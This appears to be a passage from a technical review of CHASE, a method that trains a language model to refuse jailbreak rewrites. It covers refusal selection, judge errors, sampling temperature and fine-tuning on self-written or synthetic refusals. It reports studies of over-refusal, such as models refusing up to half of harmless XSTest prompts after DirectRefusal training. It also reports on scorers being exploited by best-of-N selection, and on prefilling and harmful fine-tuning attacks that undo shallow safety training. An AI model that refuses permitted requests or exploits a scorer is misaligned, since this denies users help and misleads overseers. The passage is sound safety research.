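Some evidence suggests that refusal rates vary a lot between prompts. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 1,110 prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refuses under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, about 1.3% of the samples were not coherent refusals. If such samples had been equally likely for every prompt, about 12% of the prompts would have had at least one. Only 3.2% had a coherent answer that didn't refuse. Part of the gap may come from garbled text, which counts toward the 1.3% but not the 3.2%, but the exceptions probably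 also clustered on a few prompts.

### How far selection moves the answers

The quality score can only be used to pick from the refusals the model actually samples. With 16 samples and a p of 0.48, there are nearly eight refusals on average. With a p of 0.05, about two thirds of the rewrites that get at least one refusal get exactly one, and it becomes the target whatever its score. The targets for hard rewrites are therefore likely to be worse than those for easy ones.

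*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2024) proves that the best of n answers beats a single random answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Here, n is the number of refusals that passed the filter. The limit is 50% with one refusal, 89% with eight and 97% with 31, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

Selection also changes the distribution of answers. Imagine ranking every answer the model could write to a prompt from worst to best, and let u be an answer's position on a scale from 0 to 1. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of N tends to fall near the top, and selection makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sampling model:

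D ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the limit is about 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 3.2 nats at N = 64. A divergence of 1.8 nats means selection typically makes the chosen answer about six times as likely as under ordinary sampling.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound, although researchers long treated it as exact. The calculation assumes that no two samples are the same. If a model has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5, choosing the better one can at most double its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound differently.

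Refusals can be repetitive enough for this to matter. When Howard and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 harmful requests, 87 of its 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". A defender with a few stock refusals would diverge by less than the formula's limit, but one that writes a longer explanation each time would come close to it.

However, the bound applies to a procedure that always returns one of the model's own answers. If all 16 answers were harmful, plain best-of-N would return the highest-scoring harmful one, whereas CHASE discards them all. Beirami and colleagues also work out the divergence for a procedure that samples until an answer passes a test. If a random answer passes with probability p, the divergence is log(1/p). Since CHASE keeps only refusals, this is the minimum for its selected answers:

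- 0.7 nats at p = 0.48
- 3.0 nats at p = 0.05
- 4.6 nats at p = 0.01

When p is below about 0.16, the selected refusals therefore diverge by more than the formula's limit of 1.8 nats at N = 16. The defender generated these refusals itself, but on the hardest rewrites they are very unusual outputs for it.

The purpose of selection is to replace harmful answers with refusals, so a large divergence on these prompts isn't bad in itself. Beirami and colleagues treat a small divergence as a sign that a model keeps its abilities, but here the divergence describes only the answers selected for attack prompts. How the model changes depends on the later fine-tuning, and the effect on harmless requests needs a separate test.

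### When the judge is wrong

Both the refusal filter and the quality score can make mistakes, and a larger N gives them more opportunities.

Let α be the chance that the filter accepts an answer that isn't a refusal, and β the chance that it rejects a real refusal. Using a formula from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), the chance that the filter accepts a random answer is

q = (1 − p)α + p(1 − β)

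Apparent coverage is then 1 − (1 − q)^N, and the share of accepted answers that really are refusals is p(1 − β)/q.

Suppose that α is 2%, β is 5%, and the defender refuses a rewrite 1% of the time. Then q is 2.9%, and only about a third of the accepted answers are refusals. With 16 samples, apparent coverage is 38%, but true coverage is 15%. If the trainer picked at random among the accepted answers, about 26% of such rewrites would get a non-refusal as their target. With 64 samples, that share would rise to 58%. If p were 0.48 instead, about 98% of the accepted answers would be refusals.

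The quality score may catch some of these mistakes by ranking false refusals low, but it can't help when the filter accepts only one answer. The calculation also assumes independent errors, but a judge that misclassifies one answer to a rewrite will probably misclassify similar ones, so the errors would be concentrated in fewer rewrites.

Even careful automated judges disagree with people about what counts as a refusal. Howard and colleagues labelled answers by majority vote of three safety classifiers, then had three people label 50 of them. The people disagreed with five of the 25 answers that the classifiers had called refusals, and with none of the 25 they had called non-refusals. The human raters split two to one on all five. The sample is small, and the judges differ from those in CHASE. Still, mistaking a non-refusal for a refusal is the more worrying error when training refusals,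 because an answer that warns the user and then partly complies could become a training target.

The quality score brings a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a larger N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit a scorer's errors. If 16 refusals are equally good and the judge's scores contain only random noise, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.8 standard deviations of that noise, or about 2.3 with 64 refusals. The inflated score does little harm to the training set because the winner is still an adequate refusal.

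Systematic errors are worse. Suppose that good refusals have an average score of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while flawed ones average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15 because the judge scores them inconsistently. With two of each, the best good refusal scores about 0.73 on average and the best flawed one about 0.58. With 100 of each, these averages rise to 0.83 and 0.88, so the top-scoring refusal is usually flawed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) extends this comparison into a theory of when more samples help and when they hurt. It also derives a warning sign that can be computed from the scores alone, which a trainer could use to stop sampling early.

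CHASE filters out non-refusals before ranking by quality, so a fluent harmful answer can't win unless the judge also misclassifies it as a refusal. The remaining risk is a real refusal with a flaw that raises its score. Redirecting the user towards safe information makes up 30% of the score, so a refusal that declines and then explains too much might rank highly. The first stage used the same score as a reward, so if the defender learned a habit that raises the score, selection would favour that habit again. Using a different judge for the second stage would make this less likely.

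To rule this out, people would need to read the refusals the judge selected, which would be feasible with about 800 rewrites. Checking the judge on a random sample of refusals wouldn't be enough. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a scorer can be accurate on a model's typical answers but inaccurate on the ones the scorer selects.

### Sampling at a high temperature

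Sampling more answers helps little if they are all alike, and reinforcement learning can make them alike. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses coding models whose best-of-N results at large N worsened after reinforcement learning. It proposes training directly for the best of several answers instead of the average one. This might suit CHASE, since the second stage uses only the best refusal, but Markasserithodi and colleagues instead raise the temperature from 0.8 during reinforcement learning to 1.5 during selection.

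Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the first token of an answer has three options, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and only the last begins a refusal. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.5 increases that token's probability from about 0.3% to 3.9%. With 16 samples, the chance of drawing it at least once rises from about 5% to 47%.

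The same flattening makes refusals less likely on prompts the defender usually refuses, though the loss seems small at a temperature of 1.5. Howard and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on prompts it refuses under greedy decoding. At 1.5, it still gave a coherent refusal in 97.5% to 98.6% of samples, depending on the test set, and at 2.0 it did so in about 92% on all three sets. They tested plain requests rather than jailbreak rewrites, and did not measure how often a high temperature turns a harmful answer into a refusal, which is the effect CHASE relies on.

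Raising the temperature also makes the answers less fluent. A language model's vocabulary contains a great many unsuitable tokens, and a higher temperature makes all of them more likely. If 100,000 such tokens share a probability of 0.1% and a single sensible token has the rest, a temperature of 1.5 raises their combined probability to about 32%. One unsuitable token can spoil a sentence, and the model has 100 chances to draw one in an answer of 100 tokens.

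Samplers normally limit this by cutting off the least likely tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's default setting, top-p 0.9, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Howard and colleagues ran a pilot with this setting, and their detector still flagged 70.5% of the model's answers as degenerate text at a temperature of 1.5, and almost all of them at 2.0. They switched to p-less sampling, which adapts the cut-off to how spread out the probabilities are, and the answers stayed coherent.

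CHASE starts from this model and uses this temperature for selection, but Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report how they truncated the distribution. If they used the default and the trained defender behaved like the original, most of their samples may have been unusable. With 16 samples and a p of 0.05 among coherent answers, losing 70.5% of the samples would cut coverage from 56% to about 21%. The real loss could be smaller, because short refusals may stay coherent more often than long answers.

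Garbled text could also end up in the training set. Howard and colleagues screened for it separately because judges label such text unreliably. An incoherent answer gives no harmful help, so a judge might label it a refusal. It should then get a lower quality score than any readable refusal, but it would still be selected if it were the only candidate.

A trainer could avoid much of this by using a high temperature for only the first few tokens, because a model's opening words usually show whether it will refuse. Howard and colleagues use this pattern to detect refusals with less compute, by stopping a test answer as soon as its opening no longer matches any known refusal phrase. The same shortcut would make a large N practical, because most compliant answers would end after a few tokens. But it would miss refusals with unusual openings, so the targets would be more uniform. Howard and colleagues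 did not test either idea for collecting training data.

### Earlier uses of the method

Developers were fine-tuning models on selected answers before GRPO existed. In the best-known case, Meta's Llama 2 (2023), they fine-tuned the chat model on its highest-scoring answers and then applied PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives. CHASE uses the reverse order. Llama 2's order makes sense when a model already gives acceptable answers to most prompts, because developers can select from those answers from the start, but the rewrites in CHASE lack such answers by design.

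MART, from 2024, applied selection to safety. According to Markasserithodi and colleagues, it alternates automatic red-teaming, in which a model writes attacks, with rejection sampling of the defender's answers. The defender learns only by supervised training, without reinforcement learning to make safe answers more frequent. Each round therefore depends on how often the current defender already answers safely, although fine-tuning in one round can raise that rate for the next.

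The training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, is closest to CHASE in structure. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned the model on selected answers, then used reinforcement learning again. CHASE also alternates between the two over several cycles, because each cycle ends with fine-tuning and the next starts with GRPO on new rewrites.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world tasks, follows the same sequence and credits DeepSeek for the selection stage. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the model writes only four answers to each question. The developers keep the answers that pass several filters, including a check that the final answer is correct, which leaves about a million examples. They train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples and start the second round of reinforcement learning from that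 copy. Four samples can be enough when questions are plentiful, because developers can drop any question without an acceptable answer. CHASE, by contrast, has only about 800 rewrites and needs a refusal for every one.

A limited search of research preprints found no report from 2025 or 2026 in which a model developer describes using this combination to train refusals. Developers don't publish all their safety training, so some may use it without reporting it.

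## Fine-tuning on the selected refusals

Once every rewrite has a refusal to copy, the defender goes through one pass of supervised fine-tuning, starting from the weights that GRPO produced. For each prompt x and target answer y, training raises

log π(y | x) = Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where the sum runs over the answer's tokens, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. No judge takes part at this point, and the defender writes no answers of its own. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is 2 × 10⁻⁵, four times the rate in the GRPO stage.

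### What goes into the training set

If all of the roughly 800 refused rewrites are used, a training set with equal parts refused rewrites, refused plain requests and Alpaca answers has about 2,400 examples. That makes 150 updates at a batch size of 16.

The set's three equal parts give a 2:1 ratio of harmful to harmless examples, because two of the parts consist of refusals, so an average batch of 16 would have about 11 refusals and five helpful answers. Markasserithodi and colleagues also describe the ratio as 1:1, and argue that every update towards refusal is therefore balanced by one towards helpfulness. The 1:1 figure is right only if it compares the rewrites with the Alpaca examples and ignores the plain requests. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between three equal parts and a 1:1 ratio, and the choice could affect how often the defender refuses harmless requests.

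The number of examples of each kind is only a rough guide to their influence on training, though. The targets for the plain requests are the defender's own greedy answers, which it was already likely to write, so training on them changes the weights little and mostly preserves existing behaviour. The refusals of rewrites are less likely under the current model, at least for the harder rewrites, so they change the weights more.

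### How imitation strengthens a rare refusal

As before, let p be the chance that the defender refuses a particular rewrite, which is the total probability of all the refusals it could write. If the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, moves the weights along ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest.

Fine-tuning on a sampled refusal y moves them along ∇ log π(y | x). Averaged over refusals in proportion to how often the defender writes them, this becomes

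Σ (π(y | x) / p) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇p / p = ∇ log p

because π ∇ log π equals ∇π. The direction is the same as for plain policy gradient, but the pull is stronger by a factor of 1/p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which multiplies the pull by 1/√(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive all three results for answers that a checker marks as right or wrong.

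| Chance of refusal | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.6 | 1.05 |

When the model refuses 5% of the time (p = 0.05), imitation's gradient toward refusal is 20 times as large as plain policy gradient's and about 4.4 times as large as GRPO's. The gap with GRPO shrinks as refusals become more common and closes at 50%, above which GRPO's gradient is larger.

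These figures apply only to the first update, when the sampled refusals still reflect what the model would write. After that, fine-tuning keeps training the model towards the same fixed text, even if it has begun to refuse in other words. The derivation also assumes a refusal drawn at random, but CHASE samples at a temperature of 1.5 and picks the refusal with the highest quality score, so its targets favour some refusals over others.

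The last condition is that sampling finds at least one refusal. *ANCORA* (2026), which uses the same estimate to train models on problems with checkable answers, notes that it is exact only when there is a success. Averaged over all attempts, including the failures, the pull is

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

times that of plain policy gradient, or coverage divided by p. With 16 samples and p = 0.05, that is 11 rather than 20, and it can never exceed 16. Small groups limit GRPO even more. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives a factor of between 1.8 and 2.2 for groups of six, whatever the value of p. In CHASE, GRPO therefore comes closer to plain policy gradient than the table suggests.

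*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another way to see why imitation favours rare successes. In terms of refusals, its result is

∇ log p = Σ (1/k) ∇ coverage(k), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

where coverage(k) is the chance of at least one refusal in k samples. Plain policy gradient keeps only the first term, the chance that a single answer is a refusal. The later terms matter most when p is small, because extra samples then add the most coverage. Drawing N samples and imitating the refusals among them keeps the first N terms.

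Because sampling takes less compute than training, the selection stage can also draw more answers per rewrite than the 12 that GRPO uses. Once it finds a refusal to a rewrite, the fine-tuning data will include a refusal to that rewrite.

### How much the stronger pull explains

Markasserithodi and colleagues say that fine-tuning turns sporadic refusals into consistent ones. The gradient comparison only partly supports this. At their average refusal rate of 48%, the factors for imitation and GRPO are 2.08 and 2.00, so if every rewrite were at the average, switching to imitation would barely strengthen the gradient toward refusal. Switching helps much more if many rewrites have refusal rates of 5% or less, but the average doesn't show whether they do. Some of the improvement may come from the higher learning rate.

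The size of the gradient may also matter less than the table suggests. Many trainers use AdamW, an optimiser that scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so making every gradient 20 times larger would change little. The relative weight of each prompt would still matter. Imitation gives a rewrite with a 5% refusal rate ten times the weight of one with a 50% rate, compared with 2.3 times under idealised GRPO and equal weight under plain policy gradient. Imitation therefore shifts training towards the rewrites that the defender handles badly.

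Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these weightings. A sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum would give only correct answers under any of them. But CHASE's fine-tuning lasts about 150 updates, and the weighting can affect which rewrites improve in a run that short.

### Training without negative examples

Imitation follows the gradient of log p, so rejection-sampled fine-tuning can be seen as reinforcement learning that uses only the successful answers. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much is lost by leaving out the unsuccessful ones. They trained two models on maths problems. Each model wrote four answers to every problem, was fine-tuned on the correct ones, and then repeated the process with new answers. They call this method RAFT. A variant, RAFT++, adds the probability ratio and clipping that GRPO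 also uses.

Their averages over three maths tests were close:

| Model | Untrained | RAFT | RAFT++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6% | 52.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.1% | 25.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds and finished slightly behind. Its entropy had fallen quickly: the model had concentrated its probability on fewer answers and was less likely to find new ones. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit for the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and the model improved more later in training. They conclude that negative examples help keep a model exploring.

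CHASE samples its refusals once and trains on them once, so it doesn't have many rounds over which this slowdown could build up. A more immediate problem is that nothing directly lowers the probability of a specific bad answer. Harmful answers become less likely only because refusals take up more of the total probability. For example, an answer might begin "I can't help with that" and then help anyway. Imitating real refusals makes that opening more likely. GRPO would give the whole answer a reward of 0 and, if the group also had a real refusal, lower its probability.

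Penalties don't always help, however. When Xiong and colleagues ran plain policy gradient with a reward of −1 for each wrong answer, dropping the problems for which every sampled answer was wrong brought the largest improvement. Making all the answers to such a problem less likely doesn't show the model what to write instead. GRPO already ignores these groups, since all their advantages are zero. So imitation mainly gives up the penalties on harmful answers sampled alongside a refusal, where the contrast is informative.

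### Most of the change is in the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with the base models they were made from. They fed both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The differences were largest at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, which showed that safety training had mainly changed how an answer starts.

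The opening words of a refusal are often enough to prevent a harmful answer. Forcing the base Llama-2-7B model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, and doing the same with the base Gemma-7B cut it from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and models learn this pattern in pretraining.

This helps explain how a short round of fine-tuning can have a large effect. To make a model refuse more often, the defender mainly has to change a few token probabilities at the start of the model's answer. This also makes the refusals fragile. When Qi and colleagues placed the beginning of a harmful answer in the chat models' output, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than 50% as they supplied more tokens. In a separate test, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack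 success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the changes were again largest at the first tokens.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the examples models are trained on. In supervised fine-tuning, people rarely write an answer that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful beginnings it would need to recover from. Both explanations fit CHASE, although early in the GRPO stage the defender does write whole harmful answers to rewrites. The penalty applies to every token in those answers, so some of the learning could reach further into the answer. But the fine-tuning targets are complete refusals, which give the defender no practice in stopping partway.

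That practice might be especially useful against jailbreak rewrites. Chua and colleagues found that for some attacks, the model's internal harm signal returned only once the model was writing the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of answers, and found that the hidden states at these markers separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answers grew longer. So a model may detect the harm partway through an answer without having learned to stop.

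Qi and colleagues addressed this by adding training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Training on them changed the model's predictions at later tokens and often made it more robust to attacks that manipulate the opening of an answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model still decides early whether to refuse, but it does so in a separate token instead of the refusal phrase. It first writes an assessment and then this decision token, which controls the rest of the answer. Training changed the model's predictions most near that token.

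Markasserithodi and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues' work but don't measure how far into a response their own training has an effect. They could test this by forcing the defender to begin its answers to rewrites with a few compliant words. If it then went on to comply, the fine-tuning would have taught it mainly how to start a refusal.

### When more fine-tuning gets in the way

Longer fine-tuning might make refusals more consistent, but it could also leave too little variety in the defender's responses for GRPO to compare in the next cycle.

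In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) studied this trade-off in coding models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 problems for between 1 and 5.8 passes, then gave every version the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO. Before GRPO, more fine-tuning raised the share of single answers that were correct from 15.1% to 18.7%. But the peak chance of solving a problem in ten attempts during GRPO was 0.806 for the least fine-tuned version and 0.481 for the most.

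Aphale and Liu attribute this to lost entropy. The version with the most fine-tuning started GRPO with about half the entropy of the version with the least, and in one run its single-answer success rate had dropped to 2% by step 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups of eight answers contain only failures and provide no training signal. They calculate that more than half of groups fail entirely once the success rate falls below 8.3%. For CHASE's groups of six, the same formula gives a threshold of about 11%.

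A lack of signal can explain why the model stopped improving, but not why its success rate had fallen so far, because only 19% of groups would have given no signal at the starting rate of 18.7%. Entropy isn't a full explanation either. Label smoothing, which spreads some of the target probability over all tokens, was meant to restore variety to the most fine-tuned version, but the smoothed version's peak score under GRPO was even lower, at 0.214.

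The effect also varied with the model and the measurement. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with success rates above 35%, peaked at 0.861 to 0.891 regardless of how long the fine-tuning lasted. For the Qwen model, the gap was much smaller in an evaluation after GRPO with 128 answers per problem, where it scored 0.597 after one pass of fine-tuning and 0.553 after 5.8. Its best score, 0.643, came after 1.9 passes.

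CHASE's single pass over a smaller dataset is near the mild end of this range, and its defender kept improving over three cycles. But each cycle's new rewrites have got past the current defender, so its refusal rate on them may well be below the 11% threshold. Any further loss of variety would matter most on these rewrites, which are needed for the next cycle. A trainer could check for this with little compute by sampling a few groups before each GRPO stage and counting how many contain both refusals and harmful answers.

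### Why the model's own refusals may do less damage

A trainer could skip the sampling and fine-tune on refusals written by people or by a stronger model. The main argument for using the defender's own refusals is that they should change the rest of its behaviour less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, once by GRPO and once by supervised fine-tuning on answers from outside sources. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier abilities.

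The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight change was a much weaker predictor.

On the science questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while methods that used outside answers forgot more, whether or not they also trained on negative examples. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning on data from a GRPO-trained model matched GRPO's balance of learning and forgetting. In these tests, the source of the answers mattered more than the algorithm that used them. CHASE similarly fine-tunes on refusals from its GRPO-trained defender.

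Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, among all distributions that contain only accepted answers, rejection sampling produces the one with the smallest divergence from the model that wrote the answers. For refusals, that minimum is log(1/p), where p is the model's probability of refusing. CHASE chooses refusals by quality and samples at a high temperature, and both raise its targets' divergence above the minimum.

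These results concern abilities lost while learning a new skill. They don't show whether a model trained on its own refusals will refuse harmless requests, which it might do if it learns to associate refusal with fiction or roleplay in general. The experiments also used small models and didn't include safety training.

A third of the training examples are Alpaca instructions and answers, included to preserve the defender's helpfulness. The answers come from a public collection, so they train the defender to imitate text it didn't write. Having the defender answer the instructions itself, and keeping the good answers, would avoid this with little extra work. This wouldn't work for rewrites that the defender never refuses, because it has no refusals of its own to train on.

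## Artificial refusals for prompts the model never refuses

When none of the sampled answers to a rewritten prompt passes the refusal filter, CHASE trains the defender on a synthetic refusal from a language model that Markasserithodi and colleagues describe as an independent judge. They don't name this model, give its instructions or report how many refusals it wrote. They also didn't train a defender without these synthetic refusals, so the effect of including them is unknown.

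Almost all of the synthetic refusals go to the hardest rewrites, which the defender never refuses. In the earlier example, these made up 20% of the rewrites. With 16 samples for each of 800 rewrites, about 163 rewrites would need a synthetic refusal, and 160 of them would be ones the defender never refuses.

Those 163 would make up about 7% of a training set of 2,400 examples, but even a few examples can change a model a lot. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-7B on only ten examples from a safety dataset. The share of its answers that were safe, averaged over three tests, rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%, depending on the dataset. The effect should be weaker in CHASE because the training set also contains hundreds of the defender's own refusals.

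Artificial refusals may reduce a model's reasoning ability and make it refuse more harmless requests, and researchers have measured both effects in other training setups. The way CHASE works could also lead to wrong labels and repeated judging errors, but Markasserithodi and colleagues didn't measure either.

### Refusals in another model's words

Fine-tuning on refusals from another model also teaches the defender that model's style. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the defender write its own refusals. The method adds an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the defender that the prompt is harmful and to refuse it. The defender writes one answer to each prompt, and a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, discards unsafe answers. The defender is then trained on the remaining answers, each paired with the prompt alone, so it learns to refuse without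 being told to. Harmless prompts never get the instruction, but the same classifier checks their answers.

The researchers tested this on seven reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. The instruction usually produced a safe answer. The classifier discarded between 0.16% (Qwen3-8B) and 12.86% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B) of the answers to harmful prompts. On Qwen3-4B, training cut the share of harmful answers to HarmBench requests from 38.2% to 9.6%, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

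Lee and colleagues also compared their method with sampling without the instruction. Like Chen and colleagues, they measured safety error, which combines harmful answers with needless refusals. Qwen3-8B's safety error was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on answers sampled without the instruction, and 4.5% after training on answers sampled with it.

This isn't evidence against CHASE's selection method, because the comparison sampled five answers and kept a prompt only if all five were safe. If half of a model's answers to a prompt are safe, that rule keeps the prompt 3% of the time, while a rule requiring only one safe answer keeps it 97% of the time. The comparison therefore trained the model mostly on prompts it already handled well.

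The researchers also give a formula for how far a set of target refusals is from what the model would write itself. Let τ be the distribution of target refusals for a prompt, π the model's distribution over all answers, and π⁺ the same distribution restricted to refusals. Then

D(τ ‖ π) = log(1/p) + D(τ ‖ π⁺)

The term log(1/p), the minimum divergence given earlier, comes from refusing at all and is the same whoever writes the refusals. D(τ ‖ π⁺) measures how much the wording of the targets differs from that of the defender's own refusals. It is zero if the targets are a random sample of those refusals. For a rewrite with p = 0.001, the first term is 6.9 nats. If the targets come from another model that always refuses in a style that makes up one in 10,000 of the defender's own refusals, the second term adds 9.2 nats.

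An instruction to refuse also changes the wording of refusals, though probably by less. Suppose 80% of the defender's own refusals are bare and 20% give reasons, and the instruction changes the split to 50/50. This adds 0.22 nats. Lee and colleagues prove that the average addition is at most the average of log(1 + V), where V measures how unevenly the instruction changes the probabilities of different refusals. In this example, the limit is 0.45 nats.

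To compare real training sets, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives the tokens in a text low probabilities. For Qwen3-1.7B, the data it wrote itself had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples with reasoning from a larger model. The model gave a typical token a probability of about 65% in its own data and 14% in STAR-1. The training loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity, so it was about 4.6 times as high for STAR-1. Examples written by another model can therefore influence training more than their number suggests. However, low perplexity doesn't prove that a refusal is good, since repetitive text also has low perplexity.

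Training models on each other's data gives more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on data that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had written under the refusal instruction, and the DeepSeek model on data from Qwen3-1.7B. The DeepSeek model's safety error fell by 14.3 percentage points, but both models became worse at reasoning, with Qwen3-1.7B losing 22.6 points. Exchanging data between Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also harmed reasoning in both. The models in each pair were similar in size, so a large size difference can't explain the losses.

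Data from other models doesn't always do this. Three methods that train on data from larger models raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points, slightly more than the self-written data did. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 gave a safety error of 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for the self-written data, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by about three points.

CHASE probably risks a smaller loss than 22.6 points. The models in that test write long reasoning before they answer, and Lee and colleagues' datasets normally include answers to harmless prompts as well as refusals. If the exchanged data included both, much of the loss may come from training on another model's reasoning in the harmless answers. CHASE's defender doesn't write long reasoning, and at least some of the refusals it trains on are its own.

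### Rewording a foreign refusal

Xie and colleagues' method, Distribution-Grounded Refinement, gives the model refusals from an existing safety dataset. The model restates the reasoning and the answer of each refusal in its own words, keeping the content the same. If a restatement runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of restating the text, the researchers keep the original.

They tested this on three datasets. In DirectRefusal, every refusal comes after the same short piece of reasoning. STAR-1 has longer reasoning based on safety policies, and R1-ACT has the model assess whether a request is harmful before answering. Before training, s1.1-7B had an average reasoning accuracy of 57.8% and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time.

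| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, reworded | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewording recovered much of the lost accuracy on DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, but little on STAR-1. In a separate test with 600 training examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were reworded to 66.4% when all were.

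These runs updated all the model's weights, whereas CHASE trains only an adapter. When Xie and colleagues trained an adapter on the original DirectRefusal data, reasoning accuracy stayed at 58.0%, but the share of safe answers also stayed at 38.3%. With the reworded data, safe answers rose to 98.7% and reasoning accuracy was 59.2%. The run on the original data had exactly the same scores as the untrained model on all three safety tests, so it may have failed to train. Alternatively, the adapter may have been able to learn only from text close to the model's own.

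CHASE's defender could reword its synthetic refusals, which would require generating a few hundred short answers. The refusal filter should then check the reworded refusals, because Xie and colleagues' filters screen for excessive length and commentary, not for harmful content. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the model gave safe answers 98.8% of the time after training on the original DirectRefusal data and 91.2% after training on the reworded version.

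### Stock refusals

A model asked to write many refusals may repeat a few stock sentences. The defender could then learn to give the same short reply to anything that looks like a jailbreak, whether or not the request is harmful.

Using artificial refusals can go very badly, as DirectRefusal shows. Chen and colleagues report results for four models. Their figures match Lee and colleagues' exactly, so the two papers apparently share one set of measurements.

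| Model | XSTest refusals before | XSTest refusals after | Harmful HarmBench answers before | Harmful HarmBench answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 32.0% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 37.6% | 35.1% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1.2% | 43.6% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.4% | 50.0% | 52.3% | 32.4% |

After training, the models refused between a third and a half of the harmless XSTest prompts. In two of the four models, harmful answers on HarmBench fell by only about five percentage points. Safety improved more on some other tests. On StrongREJECT, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's harmful answers fell from 54.0% to 0.6%.

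Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern with s1.1-7B, which answered every harmless XSTest prompt before training but only 49.8% after training on DirectRefusal. They read the answers and found that the model relied heavily on phrases from its training data, such as "I should not answer this question".

However, stock phrases may not be the main cause, because a model can also learn to refuse too much from training sets with few or no harmless examples. s1.1-7B answered 81.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on the full R1-ACT dataset, but only 43.8% after training on ten harmful examples from it. The second set was smaller and had no harmless examples, so either difference, or both, could have caused the drop.

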